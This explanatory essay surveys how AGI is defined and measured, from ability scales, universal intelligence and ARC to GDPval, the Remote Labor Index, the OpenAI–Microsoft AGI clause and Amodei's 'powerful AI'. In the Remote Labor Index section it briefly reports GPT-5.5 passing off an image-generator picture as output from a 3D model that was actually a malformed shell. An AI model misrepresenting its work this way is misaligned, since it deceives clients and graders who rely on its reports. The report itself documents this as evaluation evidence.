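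Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gives scores only for these two models, although OpenAI has since released several more, including GPT-6 Astra. Todd, who hadn't run the tests, guessed that GPT-5.4 running as an agent would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. Anyone could run the tests, since the definition specifies tasks for people to grade by hand and doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions. Without fixed questions, it is harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but because people do the grading, two graders may arrive at different totals.

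Mitchell's more basic objection is that a good score on a human test may not mean the same thing for a machine. Legg and Hutter (2007) had already made this point about IQ tests in *Universal Intelligence*, arguing that a computer could get a respectable score using only special-purpose algorithms for IQ questions, while being next to useless at everything else. The theory's ten or so abilities also describe how people differ from one another, and machines may differ in quite different ways. Burnell and colleagues, who drew up their own list of ten abilities from cognitive science, expect some aspects of human thought to prove irrelevant to machines.

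Hendrycks and colleagues address part of this objection by telling graders to rephrase the questions and to treat success on any one set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. The objection also applies more to high scores than to low ones, because a model that passes a reasoning test may have been trained on something very like it. A model that can't recall what its user said yesterday has still failed at something people do at work all the time.

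### How the averaging rule changes the verdict

People who accept all ten scores could still disagree about how to combine them. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up, which amounts to taking the arithmetic mean. An alternative is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Suppose system A scores 100% on nine abilities and 1% on memory storage, while system B scores 80% on all ten. The arithmetic mean puts A ahead, at about 90% to 80%, but the geometric mean puts B ahead, at 80% to about 63%.

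| | Nine abilities | Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 1% | 90.1% | 63.1% |
| System B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

System A scores higher on the arithmetic mean, but B scores higher on the geometric mean. If the pass mark is 75%, both pass on the arithmetic mean, but only B passes on the geometric mean.

The right way to combine the scores depends on how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Adding them assumes that strengths can make up for weaknesses completely, so ten more points for hearing are worth as much as ten more for memory. Multiplying them assumes that nothing can make up for a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which is an argument for multiplying, or even for reporting only the lowest score. They do warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage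 would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores beside the total.

But the geometric mean is also flawed, because it is extremely sensitive near zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a geometric mean of exactly zero, despite the improvement between them. The score can also change greatly with differences too small for any memory test to measure reliably. If a generous grader gave GPT-5 1% for memory storage, its geometric mean would jump from zero to about 39%, while its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57% to 57.1%.

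The choice of mean affects how close to AGI a system is said to be, as with the widely quoted 57%. It doesn't affect whether a system meets Hendrycks and colleagues' threshold of 100%, because either mean reaches 100% only if every ability does.

Some researchers avoid averages. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting, for each of their ten faculties, the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. They argue that a system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real work. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes setting a threshold for each family of abilities and scoring the system by its worst result in that family. This prevents strong mathematics results from hiding very poor memory, but a good system can fail because of one badly designed test.

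### Universal intelligence

Any list of human abilities leaves out whatever people can't do, and someone has to decide where the list ends. Legg and Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, wanted a measure without either limitation. They began with some seventy informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned it into a formula:

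Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In a chess environment the observation would be the position on the board, and the reward might come with a win.

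- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1.

- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.

- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

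- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next number is 58. Both answers fit the first four numbers, but an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong.

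The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low because it does superbly in one fairly complex environment, chess, but fails in nearly all others. A crude program that records which actions have brought reward after each observation, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it earns a little reward in a huge number of environments.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, even for the crude program. Finding K(μ) requires finding the shortest program that describes the environment, which means ruling out every shorter one. Some of these programs run for a very long time and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which is which. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) cites this result, known as the halting problem, to explain why universal intelligence is incomputable. Legg and Hutter had already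 argued that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern at all. Nobody can check for every possible pattern, so in practice they use a batch of statistical tests. Similarly, one could generate many environments at random, try the agent in each and weight the results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) took up that idea.

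People have no special place in the formula. Legg and Hutter expected a person to do well in very simple environments but could not say how well in complex ones, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from human eyes and ears. They wondered whether a person's universal intelligence might be "not that high compared to some machine learning algorithms". If so, the human level is one point on a long scale, and nobody knows where it lies. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, say that on a continuous scale they don't need an exact threshold for AGI, only a clear gap between AGI and superintelligence. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score.

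Genewein and colleagues add a caution about placing today's models on the scale. AIXI is a method of learning, so it is fairly compared with the whole procedure that trains a language model, not with the finished model, whose settings no longer change.

The measure is also less objective than it looks, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, just as a recipe is shorter for a cook who already knows what a roux is. Legg and Hutter knew this, but they expected the choice between simple computers to have little effect on the ranking of highly intelligent agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective", because one can choose a computer on which some peculiar environment has a very short program, and that environment then dominates the sum. Restricting the choice to "natural"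 computers would help, but no one has been able to say which computers are natural.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises another problem. Almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, but those that take 100 or fewer determine almost the entire score. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text. The tasks people have in mind when they argue about AGI, such as running a company or proving a theorem, surely take more than that to describe, so being good at them would add almost nothing to an agent's universal intelligence, even though the formula covers them.

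### Learning efficiency and the ARC tests

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing power out of their definition. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Learning speed still affects an agent's score, since a slow learner misses rewards. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence entirely by how efficiently a system learns.

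Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill is good evidence of intelligence in people but poor evidence in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would also help them learn other things. Developers, however, can give a machine any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. The intelligence a chess program displays may therefore belong mostly to the people who wrote it. Chollet concluded that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

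He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, taking four things into account. *Scope* is the range of tasks, *priors* are what the system knows before it starts, *experience* is what it goes through while learning, and *generalisation difficulty* is how far the final test differs from that experience. Roughly, a system counts as more intelligent the greater its skill and the generalisation difficulty, and less intelligent the more priors and experience it needed. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled, but by this definition the first is much more intelligent, unless its programmer had built in the winning strategy.

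Chollet's definition is stricter than that of Hendrycks and colleagues because it gives no credit for knowledge itself, whereas they would give full marks for knowledge to a model that had absorbed every textbook. His definition is more lenient in another way, since a quick learner that knew very little could count as highly intelligent while failing most of an examination for well-educated adults.

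Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure intelligence in his sense. Each task gives the solver a few pairs of grids with coloured cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape, or to continue a line until it hits a wall. *ARC-GEN* (2025) formally defines the problem as inferring a transformation T from some pairs (s, T(s)) alone, then computing T(s) for an s that was not among them.

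The design is meant to hold each part of the definition fixed. Every solver gets the same few examples, which limits experience. The puzzles need no language or facts about the world, only ideas that Chollet believed to be close to innate in people, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. The aim is for a person and a machine to start with similar priors. Each task has its own rule, so a solver can't get far by memorising the rules of earlier tasks, which keeps the generalisation difficulty high.

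For several years, the best systems did poorly on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. By 2026, reasoning models were scoring close to the maximum, as *PotARCin* (2026) reports. Chollet's argument implies that these scores are hard to interpret, because the test controls what a system sees during a task but not what it saw before. Developers can train a model on any number of similar puzzles, so a high score might reflect that training. *ARC-GEN* describes a program that generates such puzzles. *PotARCin* investigates the problem by checking whether a system that has solved a task can also apply the rule to closely related cases, as we would expect if it understood the rule.

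Cost is another reason to be cautious about raw scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and treats this as support for Chollet's view. The support is only partial, because the survey compares the cost of running the systems, while Chollet's definition is about priors and experience. A system could be cheap to run precisely because its developers had trained it on a million puzzles beforehand.

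*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, grants that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Most patients would rather see an experienced doctor than her students, even if she now learns more slowly than they do, and few would call her less intelligent. ARC also measures a deliberately human form of intelligence, as Chollet said. An agent that was very good at learning in environments without objects or shapes would get no credit for that on ARC, but it would under Legg and Hutter's formula.

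Later versions of ARC-AGI keep this principle and make it harder to score well by brute force. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of the first version, but its puzzles combine several rules or make one rule depend on the context. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the example grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Its scoring compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take, so a system that wins only after thousands of random moves gets very little credit.

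## AGI as the ability to do paid work

Some researchers define human-level AI by the jobs it can do, regardless of its mental abilities. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed an "employment test" in a 2005 article in *AI Magazine*. To pass, machines must do the jobs that people do for pay, and Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of these jobs they can do acceptably. Nilsson's lecture slides compared it with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and listed jobs including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranked the employment test as more demanding than Goertzel's "robot college student test", which a robot passes by taking university classes and earning a degree.

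Nilsson argued for a general system that people could teach to do any job, much as an employer trains a new recruit, rather than thousands of special-purpose machines, one for each job.

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's charter, which says that AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from April 2018, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) summed up the company's aim as making machines smarter than people. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also uses this looser wording, defining AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could meet the looser definition but not the charter's, since a machine without a robot body might be smarter than everybody and still be unable to clean a hotel room.

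### Why work is an attractive test

Defining AGI by the work it can do doesn't require a theory of the mind. An employer can tell whether the accounts are right without knowing whether the bookkeeper, human or machine, understands them. The definition also concerns something that matters to nearly everyone. Most adults live on wages, and a machine that could do most jobs would threaten those wages regardless of how it scored on a memory test.

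Testing whether AI can do paid work gives earlier evidence of its abilities than economic statistics do. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out in *GDPval* that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so growth figures and adoption rates lag behind what a technology can do.

A machine might meet this definition just by having a great many narrow skills. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) respond to this worry with the example of the electronic calculator, which took over the work of human calculators but couldn't do their next jobs. They argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work, without having merely learned the test, would probably have the general skills that new jobs require. This is plausible, but much less so for an AI that can do only most of today's work, because a system that did 51% of it might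 lack exactly the skills that people would use in new jobs.

### What the charter leaves open

"Highly autonomous" leaves unclear how long a system must work alone and how much of its work people may check. "Systems" is plural, so it is also unclear whether one system must do most of the work or a thousand specialised ones may share it. Nilsson's requirement of a single teachable machine would rule out the thousand specialised systems.

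The charter's phrase "outperform humans" is ambiguous about which humans, and it sets a stricter standard than Nilsson's "acceptably". A machine that did every job exactly as well as the people now doing it would pass Nilsson's employment test but fail the charter's test if "outperform" is read literally.

The charter doesn't specify whether "economically valuable work" includes physical work or unpaid work. Nilsson meant physical work to count, since his list includes a cleaner. A parent who looks after a child at home does valuable work without pay, and a nursery would charge a good deal for it.

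The word "most" causes even more trouble, because there are several ways to count work. Suppose the people of a small town do 1,000 hours of paid work a week. A new system can do all of their desk work better than they can, but none of their physical work.

| Work | Kinds of task | Hours a week | Hourly pay | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work | 70 | 400 | $60 | $24,000 |
| Care and cleaning | 10 | 400 | $20 | $8,000 |
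| Building and repair | 20 | 200 | $40 | $8,000 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | | $40,000 |
| Share the system can do | 70% | 40% | | 60% |

The system can do most of the work measured by tasks or pay, but not by hours. If physical work doesn't count, it can do 100% by every measure. The task count is the easiest to manipulate, because someone has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. If the town's statistician merged the 70 desk tasks into 25 broader ones, the system could do only 25 of 55 tasks, or 45%, which is no longer most of them.

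Counting by pay has another problem, because work tends to get cheaper when it is automated. Suppose the system's owner charges $5 for work that used to take a person an hour. If the town buys the same amount of desk work as before, that work is now worth $2,000 a week out of a total of $18,000. The system's share drops from 60% to 11%, so it no longer passes, even though it is still as good at desk work. If the low price leads the town to buy ten times as much desk work, that work is worth $20,000 out of $36,000, or 56%, and the system passes again.

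A list of jobs and their prices frozen at some date before the system arrived would go out of date. Most American workers in 1800 were on farms, so by a list frozen that year, a fleet of driverless tractors and combine harvesters would count as AGI. If the list is instead updated every year to cover only the work people still do, machines may never be able to do most of it, because people who lose their jobs to machines move into work that machines can't do. The list is changing now. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work.

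### The AGI clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft

For several years, a lot of money depended on the charter's definition of AGI. In its 2023 public account of its structure, OpenAI stated that its board would decide when the company had attained AGI, as defined in the charter, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only technology from before that point. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and had an exclusive licence. According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, it also received 20% of OpenAI's revenue. A declaration of AGI would have been very expensive for Microsoft, and OpenAI, whose board would make that decision, stood to gain from it.

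In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. OpenAI would have AGI once it had built systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That figure comes from the press, not from the companies' public statements.

Profit is easier to define than AGI, but it depends on competition as well as ability. In the town above, a rival with an equally good system could push the price of desk work down to little more than the cost of running the computers. Neither owner would then make much money, even though both systems could do all of the town's desk work. A company that gave its AGI away would never pass a test based on profit.

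On 28 October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, even if AGI arrived sooner. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would stop when the panel verified AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would stop then or in 2030, whichever came first. The companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what test it would apply.

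The panel never had to rule. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft kept the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. On 27 April, they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, though no longer an exclusive one, and would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that it was gone. Brockman's statement that September welcoming the world to the AGI era therefore had no effect on these payments.

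OpenAI and Microsoft began with a definition, reportedly added a sum of money, then agreed on a panel to judge, and finally settled on dates. A date doesn't measure what AI can do, but any court can tell whether it has passed. The charter's wording works well enough in a mission statement, which nobody has to enforce. In a contract, each company would have had a strong interest in counting work in whichever way suited it, perhaps by tasks for OpenAI and by hours for Microsoft. The definition still has meaning, since contracts often use vague words such as "reasonable" and leave judges to apply them. But a panel on AGI would have had no earlier cases to guide it, whereas judges have centuries of cases about what is reasonable.

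OpenAI also now relies less on the term in public. It published new principles in 2026, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described as focused less on a future AGI and more on the present than its charter was. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects to update its positions as it learns more.

### GDPval

Researchers can test how much paid work AI can do. GDPval, which OpenAI built, is one of the two most prominent attempts. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each. They used GPT-4o to judge which tasks were digital, and counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

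Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks drawn from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared unlabeled products from a model and a professional, and picked the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The products could also sometimes reveal their source, because the model Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

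In the first GDPval results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for that later model. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include other tests of professional work but no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, runs its own version of GDPval and rates models against each other in Elo points, as in chess. Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the older model would win about 56% of their comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have scored lower because it stopped too soon.

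A score of 84.9% does not mean that GPT-5.5 can do 84.9% of the work in these occupations. Ties count in its favour, so matching a professional requires more than 50%. If two equally good professionals tied a fifth of the time, for example, each would win or tie 60% of their comparisons. The test also leaves out much of what people in these jobs do, including physical tasks, conversations with colleagues or clients, and nearly all the effort of finding out what the boss wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to show that AI could automate a whole profession.

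GDPval scores also depend on how tasks are counted. In the first results, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, so weighting tasks by hours would have given the models lower scores than counting each task once.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated that the time a model saves depends heavily on whether it can work unchecked. The average task took a professional 404 minutes, and an expert needed 109 minutes to check a model's attempt. If nobody checked, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professional. But if an expert checked every attempt and redid the 61% that fell short, the work went only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. Putting GPT-5.5's score into the same formula, with the same checking and running times, raises that to about 2.3 times. Even a model that never fell short could not exceed about 3.7 times, because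 each check would still take 109 minutes.

Checking may well get faster as people learn where a model tends to go wrong. But the larger savings require people to stop checking and accept the model's mistakes. Experts who re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost rated about 3% of those failures as catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

### The Remote Labor Index

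The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI on whole freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues bought most of the 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the files and the finished work. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, games and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and all 240 cost $143,991. Like GDPval, the index excludes physical work. It also excludes projects that require a team or a conversation with the client.

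Three graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work on each project as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The graders agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round, but two graders who each rejected 97% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex.

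At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. In a new round in 2026, reported in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8%, its Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | a task of about 7 hours | a project with a median of 11.5 hours |
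| What graders decide | which product is better | whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later high score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| Score of GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Some of the improvement comes from the harness and the budget. The newer agents worked with a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and they had up to 24 hours per project. The budget had been at most $30 a project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but rose to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. At $150, an agent is not much cheaper than a freelancer on the median project.

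GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals on most GDPval tasks but on very few Remote Labor Index projects. Much of the gap must come from the choice of work. GDPval has many documents and spreadsheets, which suit language models, while the index has a lot of 3D design, video and audio. The index also requires complete projects, so one missing or corrupted file can make a project fail. Someone who took GDPval as a fair sample of "economically valuable work" could say that GPT-5.5 meets the charter's definition, while someone who preferred the index could say that it falls far short. Neither is a fair sample of all work, since both leave out jobs such as cleaning.

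Models also rank differently on the index depending on whether one counts the projects they complete or the money those projects were worth. In the first round, Grok 4 completed 2.1% of projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but GPT-5's projects were worth more, at $1,180 against $858. Project length matters less on the index than on GDPval. The newer models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and the Center for AI Safety notes that they still cannot do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

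To avoid the problem of falling prices, Mazeika and colleagues value each project at what the freelancer originally charged. They measure the fall in price separately and call it "autoflation". To calculate it, they take the cheapest acceptable version of each project, whether a person or an AI made it, and work out how much less the whole set costs than it did with people alone. Suppose two projects cost $200 and $800, and an AI can do only the first, for $10. The automation rate is 50%, the AI earns $200 at the old prices, and autoflation is 19%, because the pair now costs $810 instead of $1,000.

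Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which the researchers calibrated on older models. The judge ranked newer models in roughly the right order, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders accepted 6.3%. Judging a project properly requires opening its files in professional software and inspecting them, which current agents do badly. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was a malformed shell.

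## Powerful AI, transformative AI and superintelligence

Whether people define AGI by mental abilities or by paid work, they disagree about where the human level lies. Three other terms make that question less important. "Powerful AI" means AI that surpasses nearly everybody, so it matters less which people it is compared with. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects on the world, whatever its abilities. "Superintelligence" is so far above people that the exact human level hardly matters.

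### Why Amodei avoids "AGI"

Amodei found the term AGI imprecise and also disliked the ideas associated with it. He thought that talk of uploaded minds and space exploration made people take claims about AI less seriously and carried unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. He complained that some heads of AI companies talk about the world after AGI like prophets leading their people to salvation. He suggested "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as another name, which is more exact than "powerful AI" but clumsier.

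He has also doubted that AGI will arrive at any particular moment. In an interview quoted in Schacht's *Dario on AGI*, he compared the term "AGI" to "supercomputer". Someone in 1995 could rightly have predicted that supercomputers would one day sequence genomes, but computers kept getting faster and didn't become supercomputers on any particular day.

This argument applies to powerful AI too. Amodei needs a threshold because his 2024 essay is about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. But his definition is a list of properties, which a company might achieve years apart. The natural reading is that this period starts when the last one is achieved.

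### The properties one by one

The first property is intelligence, by which Amodei means a general ability to solve problems, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. Powerful AI is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. He is presumably comparing it with the best people in each field, since a laureate in chemistry may not write well and there is no Nobel Prize for programming.

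Amodei gives three examples of what powerful AI could do, some easier to check than others. The first is proving unsolved theorems. Models can do this, as Astra's results on long-standing problems showed in 2026, and mathematicians can check the proofs. The second is writing difficult codebases from scratch. By June 2026 models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026). But he had warned in January that writing all of the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job, which includes testing, installation and managing computing resources. The third is writing extremely good novels, and no test of that would satisfy a determined sceptic. A literal comparison with Nobel laureates would come much too late, because the committees often wait decades before they reward a discovery.

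Powerful AI must also have every interface that a person has when working remotely: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Agents such as Astra already have most of this access. But Amodei also requires the system to do everything these interfaces allow, including making videos and directing people, with "a skill exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world". This is probably the strictest requirement in his definition. On the Remote Labor Index, which includes many video, audio and 3D projects, even the best agent of 2026 usually fell short of an ordinary freelancer.

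The next property is the ability to work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would. In January 2026 Amodei cited METR's estimate that Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person about four hours. A smart employee would succeed more often. Newer models can do some longer jobs, including Remote Labor Index projects that take a freelancer more than a working day.

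Tasks that take weeks are hard to test, partly because of the expense. To have one person do each of 100 three-week tasks for comparison, researchers would have to pay for about six years of work. Amodei also doesn't specify whether he means weeks of the system's time or of a person's. A system that works at 50 times human speed does in one week what would take a person almost a year.

Powerful AI has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei pictures it as the head of a biology laboratory, who runs the robots or tells people which experiments to do, as a professor tells graduate students. In his January essay he added that it could take over self-driving cars or pay people to act for it. He doesn't say which machines it must control or how well. On a generous reading, any model that can command a robot or email a technician already has this property.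 GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't measure it, since both leave out physical work.

Amodei also requires that the hardware used to train the model be able to run millions of copies of it, which he thought would fit the size of computing clusters by about 2027. This is possible because training takes an enormous number of chips, while a single copy needs only a small part of that hardware. If a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and each chip can support 30 copies on average, the company can run 3 million copies. Outsiders can't check this unless they know both the number of chips and the number of copies per chip. If a rival learned to train an equally capable model on 1,000 chips, its model would fail the definition because those chips could run only 30,000 copies.

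Amodei's definition requires a speed roughly 10 to 100 times that of a person, which models already had when he wrote it. He based the range on the models of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. A person needs about two minutes to read a page of 500 words, so those models read about 60 times as fast. Larger models tend to be slower, but he thought faster chips had roughly made up for this. But on GDPval, GPT-5 lost nearly all of its speed advantage when an expert had to check every attempt and redo the failures. Amodei allows for delays caused by other software and the physical world, but he doesn't mention the time people spend checking results.

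Finally, the copies must be able to work on unrelated tasks or cooperate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs. Copies already work separately whenever two people use the same chatbot. Small-scale cooperation exists too, and in the newer Remote Labor Index tests a second agent criticised drafts. It is much harder to test whether a million copies could run something like a research institute, and large numbers may help less than they would with people, because copies may miss the same mistakes. Suppose a worker makes a serious mistake in 10% of reports and a colleague who checks them misses 10% of those mistakes. If the colleague's blind spots are unrelated to the worker's, only 1% of reports go out with a serious mistake. If the two are copies with exactly the same blind spots, the checker catches none of the mistakes and the figure stays at 10%.

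An unsigned comment, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, rates progress against a shortened version of Amodei's list. It rates speed as achieved in some areas and the use of digital tools as well under way, but treats intelligence, long autonomous work and coordination as significant obstacles. Its rating of intelligence already looks too pessimistic for mathematics. The comment also objects that Amodei leaves out robust generalisation, abstraction and world models. But his list describes capabilities rather than mechanisms, and a system that outdid Nobel Prize winners in most fields would presumably have whatever mechanisms that requires.

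### An AGI that is not powerful AI

Suppose a company builds a system that can do any mental task a well-educated adult can, about as well and as fast, and that remembers what it learns. Each copy needs so much hardware that the company can run only 2,000 at once. This system would score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, so by their definition it is an AGI. It isn't powerful AI, because it is less capable than a Nobel Prize winner, works at human speed, and runs about a thousand times fewer copies than the "millions" required. The company has gained the equivalent of 2,000 graduates, which is useful but fewer than many universities produce each year.

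A system could also be powerful AI without being an AGI on that scale. For example, a model might outperform Nobel laureates in most fields and meet the rest of Amodei's criteria, but store no new long-term memories and rely on notes that its harness adds to its input. It could score at most 90% on the scale. Amodei, however, counts temporary learning from a model's input as a kind of learning. In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him, partly about whether models need to keep learning after training. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei placed learning from the input somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning.

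### What changed in 2026, and the dates

In 2024 Amodei used the definition as the starting point for an optimistic forecast. His January 2026 essay repeats it almost word for word, but uses it to mark the level of AI at which he began to worry about civilisation.

The thought experiment that follows the definition describes something stronger. Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people who are all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". He writes that AI can operate hundreds of times faster than people, which is above the range in his definition. He then writes that this country could take ten cognitive actions for each of ours, which is at the bottom of that range. Two million copies at 10 times human speed would fit the definition, and so would 50 million copies at 100 times human speed. The first group could do as much thinking as 20 million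 people, and the second as much as 5 billion, which is more than all the workers in the world.

Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that powerful AI would have abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners (Anthropic 2025), so a system that only equalled them would qualify. In 2026 Amodei described powerful AI as technologically "enough to do most or all jobs" (quoted in Lockwood's collection of such predictions). That goes beyond the definition, since many jobs are physical and powerful AI would need somebody to supply good robots for them.

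Amodei has always been careful to say that his dates are uncertain.

| When | Who | Forecast for powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei | could come as early as 2026, or take much longer |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| January 2026 | Amodei | could be one or two years away, or considerably further |
| February 2026 | Amodei, to Patel | could come in one to two years; 90% likely within ten |
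| June 2026 | Amodei | likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two |

Amodei's forecast is mostly an extrapolation from scaling laws, the finding that AI improves predictably as developers add computing power and training. His earliest date for powerful AI was 2026 in October 2024, and had moved to 2027 by the middle of 2026. None of his forecasts has failed, because he either said "could" or attached a condition to each. Anthropic's forecast is firmer, and its date will arrive first. The company attributed it to his 2024 essay, where he wrote only that powerful AI could come that early.

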